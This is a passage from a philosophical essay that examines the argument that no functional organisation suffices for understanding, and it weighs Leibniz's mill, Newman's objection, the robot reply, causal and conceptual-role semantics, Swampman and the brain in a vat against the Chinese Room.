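4. So no functional organisation is by itself sufficient for understanding.

The argument applies whether or not a program can capture the organisation. An oracle's answers and the firings of neurons have their places in an organisation because of what they cause, just as a program's steps do. The argument supports only the constitutive reading of the organisation claim, since laws of nature could still tie understanding to an organisation that does not fix it by itself.

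The argument is a reconstruction. Its premises come from philosophers who held them for different reasons, and not all of those philosophers would accept the conclusion.

### Where the premises come from

Gottfried Leibniz gave an early version of this argument in his *Monadology* of 1714, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the antecedents of the Chinese Room. He imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find "only parts which work one upon another", and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

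Enlarging the machine in proportion is meant to keep its organisation, so the visitor can inspect all the relations in premise 1. Leibniz supposes for the sake of argument that the machine perceives, so the mill, unlike the gymnasium, is not a case of organisation without a mind. He claims only that the workings of the machine's parts would not explain its perception. He used "perception" for any state that represents many things in one, conscious or not, so his argument concerns aboutness as well as feeling.

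Searle could not adopt the mill argument as it stands, because it would apply to brains too. The Encyclopedia notes that someone walking between the neurons of an enlarged brain would see, at best, squirts of neurotransmitters. If failing to find understanding among the parts showed that it was absent, no brain would understand anything.

Bertrand Russell gave a more general version of premises 1 and 3 in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He argued that physics gives us only the structure of the world outside our minds, that is, how events are related, and that we know what events are like in themselves only when they are our own experiences. Russell was writing about matter, decades before anyone proposed functionalism, but his view implies that someone could know every relation in a system without knowing what the related things are like in themselves.

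Searle is the main source for premise 2. In his 1980 reply to his commentators, titled "Intrinsic intentionality", he distinguished actual mental states from the intentionality that people attribute to sentences and thermostats for their own purposes. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he calls a feature intrinsic if it exists independently of any observer. An object's mass is intrinsic because the object would still have it if we all died, whereas its being a bathtub depends on people who use it as one. He holds that consciousness and intentionality are intrinsic in this sense, and that neither reduces to anything else.

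Searle also describes functionalism much as premise 1 describes functional organisation, and lists it among six theories he finds implausible. But he needs to be careful with premise 3, because in the abstract of his 1980 paper he takes it to be an empirical fact that causal features of the brain produce intentionality. He can't also hold that no causal facts settle whether a system has intentionality, so he has to distinguish the brain's causal features from the pattern they form.

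David Chalmers comes closest to giving the whole argument, though his subject is consciousness rather than understanding. In "Consciousness and its Place in Nature" (2002), he argues that physical descriptions concern only structure and dynamics, and that truths about consciousness do not follow from them. He does not conclude that organisation is irrelevant, because he thinks the laws of nature connect the right organisation with consciousness. In his work on neural networks, he also defends the possibility that they have content of their own.

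### A banknote, a sister and an arch

Whether these premises fit together depends on what "intrinsic" means. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains of Searle's "exasperating proliferation of meanings" for the word and lists three. Searle most often uses it to mean real, as opposed to derived or observer-relative. But when he writes that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, he sometimes means that physical properties do not determine syntactic ones, and sometimes that syntactic properties cannot be defined in physical terms.

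Those last two uses are no help with premise 2. They concern whether one thing is intrinsic *to* another, and to say that understanding is not intrinsic to organisation, meaning that organisation does not determine it, is simply to state the conclusion. Observer-independence is a better candidate for the premise. Philosophers also commonly use "intrinsic" in two other ways that could be relevant here, so there are three senses to compare:

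- A feature is *observer-independent* if a thing has it whether or not anyone interprets or uses the thing in a certain way.
- A feature is *internal* if having it does not depend on anything outside the thing.
- A feature is *non-relational* if having it does not consist in relations at all, even relations among the thing's own parts.

A banknote's value is not intrinsic in any of these senses, because the note would be just a piece of printed paper if people stopped accepting it as money. Being a sister does not depend on interpretation, since a woman whose brother was adopted by another family at birth is his sister even if nobody knows it. But it depends on something outside her, because she would not be a sister if her parents had had no other children, even if she were otherwise the same.

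Stones form an arch only if they lean against each other in a curve so that each keeps its neighbours from falling. The same stones in a heap are not an arch, although no single stone has changed, so being an arch consists in relations. These relations hold among the arch's own parts, if we count its footings as parts and leave aside the gravity that loads it. They would still hold if every observer disappeared.

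| Feature | Observer-independent | Internal | Non-relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a banknote | no | no | no |
| Being a sister | yes | no | no |
| Being an arch | yes | yes | no |

Uncontroversial examples of non-relational features are harder to find. Mass, Searle's example, is observer-independent, but physicists characterise it by how strongly a body resists a push and attracts other bodies. Philosophers who believe in non-relational features often point to the quality of an experience, such as the way a pain feels.

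Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He thought that what we find inside a piece of matter is only comparatively inner, because it consists of further relations among the parts, and he contrasted this with what would be absolutely inner. In 2011, Derk Pereboom used the distinction to discuss whether physics leaves something out of its account of the mind.

The arch also shows that a feature can be relational for a part and internal for the whole. Being the keystone is a relational feature of one stone, because it depends on where the other stones are, but having a keystone is an internal feature of the arch. Similarly, a functional role is a relational feature of the state that plays it, but a short-arm organisation is an internal feature of the system, apart from the arrival of its inputs. So the contrast between relational roles and intrinsic understanding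 is less sharp than it first appears, since the roles belong to a person's states and the understanding belongs to the person.

### Which sense the argument needs

If "intrinsic" means observer-independent, premise 2 is easy to accept, because speakers of Chinese don't need an observer to interpret them in order to understand Chinese. But premise 3 is then false, because the relations among the stones make them an arch, and they are an arch regardless of any observer.

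Suppose instead that "intrinsic" means internal. Premise 2 is now controversial, since what a person understands by a word may depend partly on her surroundings. Premise 3 is still false, for the same reason as before. A similar principle is true, that a thing's relations to *other* things don't fix its internal features. For example, we can't work out a woman's height from knowing that she is somebody's sister. But the relations in a short-arm organisation hold mostly among the system's own states, and these relations do fix its internal features, as the relations among the stones do.

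Only the non-relational sense makes premise 3 plausible. If a feature doesn't consist in relations, it is hard to see how facts about relations alone could determine whether a thing has it. Premise 1 is true, and the conclusion follows. But premise 2 is then a much stronger claim, that understanding does not consist even in relations among a person's own thoughts, memories or neurons.

Searle's comparison of mass with bathtubs doesn't support this stronger claim, because it concerns only whether a feature depends on observers. Another of his views seems to count against the claim. He holds that we can make sense of an unconscious intentional state only as one that is accessible to consciousness. A Chinese speaker who is fast asleep still understands the word for "hamburger". If her understanding while she sleeps is a matter of the conscious thoughts she could have, it consists in a relation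 between her present state and those possible thoughts. So her understanding would be relational at least whenever she isn't thinking of hamburgers.

Someone can reject functionalism and still believe that understanding is relational. In *Fear and loathing (and other intentional states) in Searle's chinese room* (1990), Dale Jacquette defends the thesis that intentionality is a primitive and irreducible relation that biological phenomena exemplify.

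No single sense of "intrinsic", then, makes all three premises true without further argument. The reasoning is tempting because it is easy to switch senses partway through. It starts from the fact that a speaker understands without an interpreter, but its conclusion requires that her understanding not even partly consist of relations.

### Two coins and the drinks machine

A defender of premise 3 might appeal to the mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection to Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if we know only that *some* relations with a certain structure hold among certain things, we know almost nothing about those things except how many there are.

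We can see this by taking the drinks machine and removing everything but its bare structure. The words for coins and drinks go, and so does the idea that one thing brings about another. What remains is this:

There are two things, x and y, and four relations, J, K, L and M. J holds only from x to y, K and M only from y to x, and L only from x to itself.

Each relation stands for an entry in the machine's table. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so given a copper coin and a silver coin on a desk, we can choose four sets that do what the description requires.

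| Relation | Entry in the machine's table | Pair of coins |
|---|---|---|
| J | a nickel, no output: from S1 to S2 | (copper, silver) |
| K | a nickel, a drink: from S2 to S1 | (silver, copper) |
| L | a dime, a drink: from S1 to S1 | (copper, copper) |
| M | a dime, a drink and a nickel: from S2 to S1 | (silver, copper) |

If x is the copper coin and y is the silver coin, they satisfy the whole description. Two shoes or two planets would satisfy it too.

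The method works for any structure. Suppose a relation R holds among n things, a₁ to aₙ. Take any other n things, b₁ to bₙ, and let R* be the relation that holds from bᵢ to bⱼ exactly when R holds from aᵢ to aⱼ. R* has the same structure as R, and it exists as long as the b's do, because it is only a set of pairs of them. If there are several relations, the same method works for each.

Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that his claim that we know only the structure of the physical world was "either false or trivial". He said he had not really meant it, because he had always assumed that we also know some actual relations, such as closeness in space and time.

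Newman's objection refutes one possible version of functionalism, on which having the right bare structure is enough for understanding Chinese. If that were true, a heap with enough grains of rice would understand Chinese. But functionalists don't usually define mental states in this way. The Ramsey sentence of the drinks machine keeps the words for coins and drinks, and it requires a nickel to cause the machine to change state. Nothing that happens to the copper coin turns it into the silver coin, and no coin on the desk releases a drink. The two coins therefore fail for much the same reason as Searle's wall, whose match with a program also came from a pairing someone had made up.

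If the relations must be causal, whether a system has a certain organisation is a substantial question that counting its parts won't answer. But this requirement changes what premise 1 can mean. A functional organisation still consists wholly in relations, but they must be of a particular kind, which a purely structural description doesn't specify. A critic who cannot infer missing understanding from structure alone may therefore ask what causal relations themselves depend on.

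### What causal relations rest on

Suppose S2 is the position of a lever. The lever holds back a can because it is rigid, and it is rigid because its atoms are bound together. The bonds depend on electric charge. Physicists explain what charge is by describing how charged particles attract or repel each other, which is another causal relation. At every stage we explain what something does by what something else does.

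Some philosophers in Russell's tradition think this account must be incomplete. They argue that for one thing to act on another, both must have some nature besides their actions, or there would be nothing to act. On this view, causal relations need a non-relational ground. In 1980, Sydney Shoemaker defended an opposing view, that a property is what it is because of the causal powers it gives to things. If he is right, charge has no hidden nature beyond how charged things behave. An experiment could hardly settle the dispute, because any effect that a hidden nature had on the instruments would be one more causal relation.

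Even if a ground is necessary, functionalists can accept this, since they already hold that every functional role has a realiser, and a realiser may well have a nature of its own. They deny only that its nature matters beyond enabling it to play the role. An arch needs stones hard enough to bear the load, but it is still an arch whether they are granite or limestone.

The need for a ground also doesn't show that a system could have the organisation without understanding. If causal relations require a ground, any system with the organisation already has one. Critics would have to show that some grounds bring understanding and others don't, even when they support exactly the same causal relations. The general argument for grounds doesn't show this, because it applies equally to brains, pipes and levers.

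A critic might respond that if organisation always needs a ground, it is not sufficient *by itself* for anything. But in that sense, being curved and self-supporting is not sufficient by itself for being an arch either, because there must be stones or bricks arranged that way. This gives us no reason to believe that being an arch involves anything more than such an arrangement.

### Structure and dynamics

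Chalmers's argument is more specific because it starts from a feature of minds that appears to resist explanation by relations. It has three steps:

1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
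3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.

It follows that one cannot deduce truths about consciousness from even a complete physical description. A description of a functional organisation is also about structure and dynamics, so the same would hold for it.

The arch is not a counterexample to step 2. It is a truth about structure that some stones form an arch, so Chalmers can accept that we can deduce it. The argument depends on whether truths about the mental feature in question are also truths about structure.

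For consciousness, step 3 has some independent support. A review of Searle's 1992 book in The New York Review of Books describes how physicists reached their conception of the world by "peeling off" the effects of things on our senses. They assigned colours and sounds, as we experience them, to the mind and tried to describe what was left. It would not be surprising if we couldn't work out how red looks from a description constructed in this way. Frank Jackson's example of Mary (1982) also supports step 3. Mary has learned every physical fact about colour vision in a black-and-white room, yet she seems to learn something new when she first sees something red.

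It is less clear that understanding is like seeing red. A scientist who knew every causal relation inside a Chinese speaker's head, and between the speaker and her surroundings, could presumably work out that a certain word is the speaker's word for hamburgers, that the speaker would not use it for a steak, and what she would infer from hearing it. The scientist might even learn Chinese this way, whereas Mary can't come to see red by studying someone else's brain.

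A critic may object that the scientist has worked out only that the speaker behaves, and functions internally, *as if* she understood the word. But then the critic must say what else understanding the word involves. If the answer is a conscious experience of its meaning, Chalmers's argument may apply, but only with a further premise that connects understanding with consciousness. Searle accepts such a premise, although his version requires only that intentional states be accessible to consciousness. Chalmers's argument doesn't supply one. In *The Conscious Mind*, he distinguishes the mind as something that feels from the mind as something that causes behaviour, and holds that such things as learning and memory, understood as causes of behaviour, can be explained by the functions they perform.

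### Organisation as a type

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, offer a different reason for thinking that causal organisation is not enough. One view they criticise is Kanai and Ma's, that consciousness depends on causal organisation belonging to the system itself. They agree with Kanai that such organisation is independent of observers, since voltages constrain other voltages however anyone describes them. But they argue that "the right organisation" still names only an abstract type, a class of concrete systems that share a pattern. If two physically different systems have the same organisation, that organisation can't be identical with either of them. They also argue that somebody still has to decide which patterns count as the right ones.

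They write mainly about consciousness, but they draw the same conclusion about understanding. If types of organisation are too abstract to constitute a mind, that would support premise 3 without relying on any claim about syntax.

The problem is that every general term, such as "arch" or "living cell", names a type. A granite arch and a brick arch belong to the same type, and each really is an arch, though neither is identical with the type. People decide which types are worth naming, but this does not determine which things belong to them. If understanding is a type of organisation, a speaker can belong to that type even if no one has defined it.

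Bishop and Nasuto's second objection is that systems with the same causal profile can differ in what they physically are. A living thing keeps itself in existence through its metabolism, so it has something at stake, and another system could share its causal profile without having anything at stake. Bishop and Nasuto illustrate this with thermostats and neurons, which both involve voltage changes that lead to further changes of state. This similarity doesn't make either of them conscious.

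This example shows only that a very coarse organisation is not enough, which functionalists already accept. A finer-grained causal profile includes metabolism, whose chemical reactions supply energy, repair membranes and produce the enzymes that make other reactions possible. A system with neither metabolism nor anything that works like it would therefore differ from an organism in its causal organisation as well as its material.

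Bishop and Nasuto's positive account confirms this. They take from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen the idea of "closure to efficient causation", a relation among components in which the activity of the whole system produces and maintains each one. They attribute the relevant properties to "the relational organisation of the whole", and they allow that a non-biological system might have the necessary dynamics. So closure is also a type that systems made of different materials could share. If that is a good objection to Kanai's organisation, it is an equally good objection to theirs.

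Bishop and Nasuto might reply that they identify each *instance* of consciousness, rather than consciousness as a type, with a particular physical process, and that different processes may constitute consciousness in different organisms. But functionalists can say the same, since in any given system a particular physical state plays the role. The two views must therefore differ in how they explain why some processes are instances of consciousness and others are not, and Bishop and Nasuto's explanation again appeals to organisation.

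They do regard this organisation as very unlike a machine's. They cite mathematical work by Rosen and his former student Aloisius Louie, which they take to prove that closure is all or nothing and that no accumulation of mechanical components could produce it. Even if they are right, that would support the program claim rather than the organisation claim. A functional organisation can be any pattern of causes, including one that no program or designed mechanism can have, so a living body's closure would be a good candidate for an organisation that is sufficient for understanding even though no program is.

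Two of their biological examples also fit functionalism better than they suggest. One is a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by rat neurons living on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors. Bishop and Nasuto report that the robot showed no evidence of independent agency or understanding, and conclude that the right tissue is not enough without the organisation of a whole organism. A functionalist would have expected this result, because a layer of cells in a dish lacks the organisation of a rat's brain. The result counts more against the view that the material alone makes the difference.

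Their other example is *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that contracts when something disturbs it. After repeated disturbances it becomes less likely to contract, and the effect is reversible. Biologists have traced this simple kind of learning to calcium signals, an enzyme and changes in receptors on the cell's surface. Bishop and Nasuto say that the learning *is* these molecular processes, although other processes may constitute learning in other organisms. But biologists count all of these processes as learning because of how experience changes later responses. That is a functional role, which these molecular processes realise in *Stentor*.

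Bishop and Nasuto also appeal to Mary. In their version, she has a complete functional and computational description of colour vision, and learns what it leaves out when she sees red. In Jackson's example, however, she knows *all* the physical facts, including those about metabolism. So if her case shows that consciousness is more than functional organisation, it seems to show that it is more than metabolism too.

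### What premise 3 takes for granted

Functionalists reply that causal relations make a system understand, roughly as the relations among stones make them an arch. Premise 3 is false as a general principle about observer-independent or internal features, because arches and similar things are counterexamples. A critic could restrict the premise to understanding, but it would then be the claim that relational facts do not by themselves determine whether a system understands. The argument was supposed to prove that claim, and no functionalist will grant it as a premise.

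If the critic goes back to the non-relational sense, premise 3 no longer conflicts with the arch. But premise 2 now makes the assumption that premise 3 made before, that understanding does not consist in relations, and functionalists deny it there too.

Anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument has to deny a premise, so an argument is not necessarily faulty because opponents reject a premise for the same reason they reject the conclusion. The critic is entitled to assume premise 3 if there is a good reason to believe it that does not depend on already rejecting functionalism.

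Leibniz's mill may provide such a reason. Someone who knows what an arch is can work out that a set of stones forms one if we tell her how they lean on each other. But even if we told her everything about how the parts of a brain act on each other, it is not obvious that she could work out that its owner understands anything. Understanding therefore seems to differ from being an arch in a way that does not depend on a theory of the mind.

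But working out that the stones form an arch requires knowing what it takes to be an arch. Someone who knew the speed of every molecule in a room could not work out that the room was warm unless she also knew that temperature depends on the molecules' average energy. She would be wrong to conclude from this that warmth was something more than the molecules' motion. The visitor to the mill may be in the same position, because nobody has given him an adequate account of what understanding consists in.

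A critic can fairly reply that physicists eventually explained what temperature is, while functionalists have not yet explained what understanding is. Until they do, the comparison with temperature shows only that the visitor's failure has more than one possible explanation. Similarly, the arch is a counterexample to a general principle, but it does not show that understanding resembles an arch. To find out whether it does, we need to look at what grasping the meaning of a word involves.

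## Whether understanding is itself relational

Searle says the obvious difference between his English and his Chinese is that he knows what the English words mean. He then asks what this knowledge consists in, and why we couldn't give it to a machine. He answers that he understands English because he is an organism with a biological structure that can produce understanding under certain conditions. He may be right about what causes his understanding, but his answer doesn't explain what it is to understand a word.

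Most people who know the word "hamburger" have seen hamburgers, eaten them, or heard about them from people who have. They also connect the word with other things they know, for example that hamburgers contain meat, or that a man who storms out when his hamburger arrives burned probably hasn't eaten it. These are all relations, either between a person and the world or among the person's own thoughts. If understanding the word consists in relations like these, the argument from relational roles fails, because it depends on understanding being intrinsic, meaning that it doesn't consist in relations at all.

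### A robot that meets hamburgers

Defenders of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room can't understand "hamburger", because it has never had any contact with hamburgers. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The robot could fry hamburgers and learn the word as a child might, by looking at one while somebody names it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden, Dennett, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad among those who have at some time endorsed a version of this reply.

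Searle first responds that the reply gives up strong AI. By adding causal relations with the outside world, its defenders tacitly concede that understanding is more than manipulating symbols. He is right, but a functionalist who is not a computationalist can accept this. On that view, the program claim is true and the organisation claim is false.

In his second response, he imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Unknown to him, some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs. When a hamburger comes into view, he gets another squiggle and looks up another rule. He calls himself the robot's homunculus, the little man inside the head who is supposed to do the seeing, but he doesn't know what is going on. The sensors have only given him more symbols, so he understands no more Chinese than before.

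The man can do the computer's job, but he can't respond to light as the camera does. The functionalist is interested in the whole organisation, from the camera that detects a hamburger to the arm that picks it up, and the man is only one part of that. As in the systems reply, then, his ignorance may not show that the whole system fails to understand. The Encyclopedia adds that if we asked the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might name an old friend, whereas Searle, if we telephoned him, would say he sees the same four walls. If the robot smashed up Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty of anything. These differences, like Cole's room that answers in both Chinese and Korean, suggest only that if there is any understanding, it is not Searle's.

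Tim Crane argued in 1991 that if Searle went out and acted among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. He probably would, but only because he would see the hamburgers for himself. The man in the robot never sees them, so Crane's point doesn't show that he would understand the symbols.

Fodor made a more general objection in *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980), his commentary on Searle's paper. He agreed that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link between the robot and the world, but he thought it a fallacy to conclude that no causal link would be the right kind.

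Fodor's objection to the inference is correct. He also admitted that nobody knew what the right links were, so he did not yet have a theory to replace Searle's view. He and others spent much of the next decade looking for one.

### From hamburgers to the word

According to the simplest causal theory, a state in someone's head is about whatever causes it. Suppose a state H occurs in a woman's brain when she sees a hamburger, and leads her to say "hamburger". On this theory, H is about hamburgers because hamburgers cause it.

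Fred Dretske made the idea more exact in 1981 with the notion of information. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if, in the circumstances, there would be no smoke without one. Similarly, H carries the information that there is a hamburger on the plate if

P(hamburger | H and k) = 1, while P(hamburger | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. In words, H makes it certain that there is a hamburger, and without H it would not be certain. No interpreter comes into this definition. Smoke carries information about fire even if nobody sees the smoke.

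The theory has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose that in bad light a fishcake in a bun also triggers H. H then guarantees only that a hamburger or a fishcake is present. If H is about whatever it carries information about, it is about hamburgers-or-fishcakes, and the woman who says "hamburger" at the sight of a fishcake is right. But she is wrong, so the theory has to distinguish the causes that determine what H is about from those that merely trigger it.

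In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, Fodor proposed to do this by asking which causal link depends on which. Fishcakes trigger H only because they look like hamburgers, so they would not trigger it if hamburgers did not. But hamburgers would still trigger H if fishcakes stopped doing so, as they would in better light. The link with fishcakes therefore depends on the link with hamburgers but not the other way round, so H is about hamburgers. Critics have doubted whether anyone can explain this one-way dependence without already assuming what H is about.

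Even if Fodor's proposal works, meeting his condition doesn't seem to be enough for understanding. A restaurant could install a device that beeps at hamburgers and occasionally beeps at fishcakes by mistake. The state that makes it beep might satisfy his condition, but few people would say that the device understands the word "hamburger". It seems to do nothing with that state except beep.

### From the word to other thoughts

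According to conceptual role semantics, an expression's meaning depends on how a person uses it in thinking. For "hamburger", we could begin by listing what leads the woman to accept sentences that contain the word, what she concludes from them, and what she does as a result:

- Seeing a meat patty in a bun leads her to accept "That is a hamburger".
- From "He ate a hamburger" she concludes "He ate meat".
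- From "The hamburger was burned to a crisp" she concludes that whoever ordered it may complain.
- If she wants a hamburger and believes that the counter sells them, she goes to the counter.

We then replace "hamburger" with a variable throughout, as we did with the states of the drinks machine. Whatever fills that role in a person's thinking means hamburger, whether it is an English word, a Chinese word or a pattern of firing neurons. The real list would be far longer and would describe the roles of "meat", "order" and the other words at the same time.

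This theory explains what the restaurant's device lacks, and why the claim that Schank's story programs understood stories is unconvincing. Schank counted a program as understanding a story if it could construct a causal chain linking the story's events. Such a program could connect hamburgers with ordering, eating and paying, but with little else. The Encyclopedia reports that by 2015 Schank himself held that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". A conceptual role theorist need not agree about every possible computer, but can agree that a few links about restaurants fall far short of the role that "hamburger" plays for a customer.

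One problem for the theory is that no two people make all the same inferences. A butcher knows things about hamburgers that his vegetarian daughter doesn't, and if every inference contributed to meaning, they would mean different things by "hamburger". Defenders can say that only some inferences count, or that similar roles are enough for similar meanings, but they have not agreed on which inferences count or how much similarity is enough.

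A further problem arises if the roles include only what happens inside the body. The woman might have a double on a planet with a dish that looks and tastes like a hamburger but contains no beef, just as the person in the earlier example has a double on a planet with a liquid similar to water. The double's word "hamburger" would lead to the same inferences but refer to the local dish.

In 1986 Block responded by combining the two kinds of theory. In his two-factor account, the meaning of a word has an inner part, its role in the speaker's thinking, and an outer part, its relation to things in the world. The two can vary independently:

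| Speaker and word | Role in her thinking | What the word refers to |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's word "hamburger" | the usual one | hamburgers |
| Her double's word "hamburger" | the same | the other planet's dish |
| The Chinese word for hamburgers, which the woman has picked up in Beijing as the name of something colleagues eat out of paper wrappers | different | hamburgers |

The inner part helps explain behaviour. The woman and her double both go to a counter when they want what they call a hamburger. In Beijing, she might turn down her colleagues' lunch and go looking for a hamburger, because she hasn't connected the two words. The outer part explains why her sentence about hamburgers can be true when the same sentence from her double is false.

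Both parts consist of relations, and a functional organisation with long-arm roles can include both. Neither depends on an interpreter. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a photograph of Turing, which is still a photograph of Turing when somebody takes it for a picture of another man. What the photograph is about depends on how it was made, and the viewer's interpretation is a hypothesis that may be wrong. A photograph understands nothing, but the example shows that aboutness can be relational without coming from the viewer. A speaker's thoughts have original intentionality, meaning that their aboutness does not come from an interpreter, but this is therefore no evidence that their intentionality is non-relational.

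None of these theories is generally accepted, so a functionalist can't simply point to one as correct. But someone who relies on the premise that understanding is non-relational has to rule out every theory of this kind, including those nobody has worked out yet. The fishcake and the butcher's daughter are problems for particular theories and don't show that the whole approach is mistaken.

### A double without a past

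Dretske came to think that a state's history explains how it can be mistaken. For example, a child's brain has a state that tends to occur when hamburgers are nearby. Adults are pleased when the child says "hamburger" at the right moments, and through learning, the state comes to control what the child says because it indicated hamburgers. From then on, its function is to indicate hamburgers, and it fails to perform that function when a fishcake sets it off. Natural selection can give states functions in a similar way.

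This theory has a strange consequence in the Swampman thought experiment, where lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a woman who has eaten hamburgers for years. The copy walks into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and complains when it arrives burned. On Dretske's account, she has no thoughts about hamburgers, because none of her states acquired its function through learning or evolution. The Encyclopedia compares such states to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin.

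A system's history is causal, but it is not part of its functional organisation in Block's sense, which covers only what the system does now and would do in other circumstances. The woman and her copy differ only in what happened before the lightning struck, so they have the same functional organisation. They even share long-arm roles, because a hamburger on the table now affects them both in the same way.

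If Dretske is right, the copy has the woman's whole organisation without her understanding. The organisation claim would then be true even on the lawful reading, because the laws of nature presumably permit such an accident, however improbable. But the copy would fail to understand "hamburger" because she has no past relation to hamburgers, and this would defeat the argument from relational roles. A functionalist can't refute the organisation claim just by showing that understanding is relational, since it may depend on relations that are not part of the organisation.

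Some functionalists define a state's function partly by its history, and they could say that the copy lacks the right organisation. This is largely a choice about how to use the word "organisation". Either way, Dretske's condition gives biological material no special importance. He agreed with Searle in 1985 that adding machines don't really add, because we do the adding when we use them. But as the Encyclopedia observes, his account seems to allow that an artificial system could get the right kind of history by learning.

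The verdict on Swampman is hard to accept. If a friend told the copy the story about the burned hamburger, the copy would draw the usual conclusions and could explain what a hamburger is. Dretske can reply that people are misled by her similarity to someone who does understand. Still, it seems more plausible that history explains how speakers usually come to understand words than that understanding requires it. Searle would have to reject the verdict too, because he thinks the present operation of a brain is enough for understanding.

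### A brain in a vat

In his reply to the commentators on his 1980 paper, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle imagines being a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat. He says he "could have exactly the same mental states I have now", though most of them would be false or otherwise unsatisfied. For example, he would believe there was a hamburger in front of him when there was only fluid. He concludes that, "at least in one important sense", the operation of the brain matters to the content of thoughts and the impact of the outside world does not.

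The example is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how long the brain has been in the vat. If surgeons removed Searle's brain last night, it had already encountered hamburgers, and Dretske could agree that it still thinks about them. Searle needs a brain that has always been in a vat, with a computer supplying the signals that would normally come from the eyes and tongue. Putnam argued in 1981 that such a brain might use sentences that sound like English, but its words would not refer to what ours do. Its word "vat" would not refer to vats, so it couldn't wonder whether it was a brain in a vat. By the same reasoning, its word "hamburger" would not refer to hamburgers.

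Putnam and Searle may both be right, if they are talking about different kinds of content. Putnam's argument concerns wide content, which depends partly on a person's surroundings. Chalmers takes Searle to mean narrow content, which, like Block's narrow states, depends only on what is inside the person. He points out that this blocks the robot reply, because connecting a system with no narrow content to a camera and outside objects won't give it any.

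The brain in a vat is a better answer to the robot reply than the man in the robot's head, since it doesn't rely on what a person in an unusual position fails to notice. But it doesn't support the premise that understanding is non-relational, because all the relations among the brain's own states survive in the vat. Each neuron still sets off the same neurons, and the thought of a hamburger still leads to thoughts of meat and onions. So even if the brain keeps its understanding, the example shows only that this understanding is internal, and it could still consist entirely of relations among the brain's states.

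The inner part of Block's theory is an account of this kind. Chalmers expects Searle to object that a relation between two meaningless symbols can't give meaning to either of them. Harnad had made a similar objection in 1990, with the example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese. Every definition she looks up contains only more Chinese words, so she never learns what any of them mean.

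The example is convincing about a dictionary, but a dictionary contains only words. A person's inner states also include sights, tastes and intentions to act, and the brain in the vat has the states that normally go with these. Harnad proposed grounding symbols in icons derived from the senses. A conceptual role theorist can say that "hamburger" gets its inner meaning from its connections with such states as well as with other words. Searle may answer that these states are just more symbols until something gives them meaning. He would then need to explain what gives them meaning, and why their place in the whole system doesn't.

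The functionalist also faces a difficulty. Chalmers asks whether it makes sense to say that a single symbol has content if content comes only from a pattern of interactions. It might be more natural to attribute the content to the pattern. But a stone can be a keystone only in an arch, and it is still a keystone. Similarly, "hamburger" could have its own meaning, but only as part of a larger pattern.

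It is less clear that inner relations could make a thought be about hamburgers in particular. The woman and her double on the other planet have states with the same inner roles but refer to different dishes. If Searle wants the lifelong vat brain to be wrong that there is a hamburger in front of it, he needs something inside the brain that picks out hamburgers without help from the world. Inner roles may be unable to do this, but he hasn't explained how anything else in the brain could. On a more modest account, narrow content concerns what Dennett in 1982 called a person's "notional world", the world as the person takes it to be. The vat brain's notional world contains hamburgers, and the relations among the brain's states might be enough for that.

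### The feeling of understanding

Suppose a waiter in Beijing calls out the Chinese word for "hamburger" and two customers hear it, only one of whom knows Chinese. The sound is the same for both, but hearing it seems to be a different experience for the one who understands. If her understanding consists in this experience, and the way an experience feels is non-relational, then the premise that understanding is non-relational has some support.

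Searle moved towards a view like this over time. In 1980 he wrote mainly about understanding and intentionality. Ten years later he held that a state has content only if it is conscious or could become conscious, and in 2010 he described the conclusion of the Chinese Room argument as about "consciousness or intentionality". The Encyclopedia notes that the original argument does not directly support this change. Terry Horgan took the later view in 2013, writing that the real moral of the Chinese Room is that original intentionality requires "internal states with intrinsic phenomenal character that is inherently intentional", where phenomenal character is what it is like to be in a state. In 2012 Harnad argued that even a robot whose symbols are grounded in the world would still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

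Feeling that you understand something is not enough for understanding it. A German who reads "hamburger" on an English menu may feel certain that it means a person from Hamburg, as it does in German. His feeling of understanding may be just like that of someone who reads the word correctly, but he has misunderstood it. Searle acknowledges in a note that "understanding" implies success as well as the possession of mental states, though he sets success aside for his argument.

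Understanding also probably does not require a particular feeling. The Encyclopedia describes someone who hears a question about the sum of 5 and 7, has the experience of hearing a question about 10 and 14, and answers "12". Similarly, a cook might hear "hamburger" with the experience other people have when they hear "omelette", and still make a hamburger, charge for one and describe one correctly. It would be odd to say he doesn't understand the order. Followers of Wittgenstein would add that we teach and learn words by what people say and do, so private experiences of this kind make no difference.

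Horgan could allow that the cook understands and insist only that he must have some experience or other. That seems defensible, but the experience then no longer helps explain what his understanding is *of*. If the experience that goes with "omelette" would serve equally well for "hamburger", it can't be what makes the cook's thought concern hamburgers. The obvious candidates for that are his dealings with hamburgers and with other words. Consciousness might then be necessary for understanding, while the rest of understanding would be relational.

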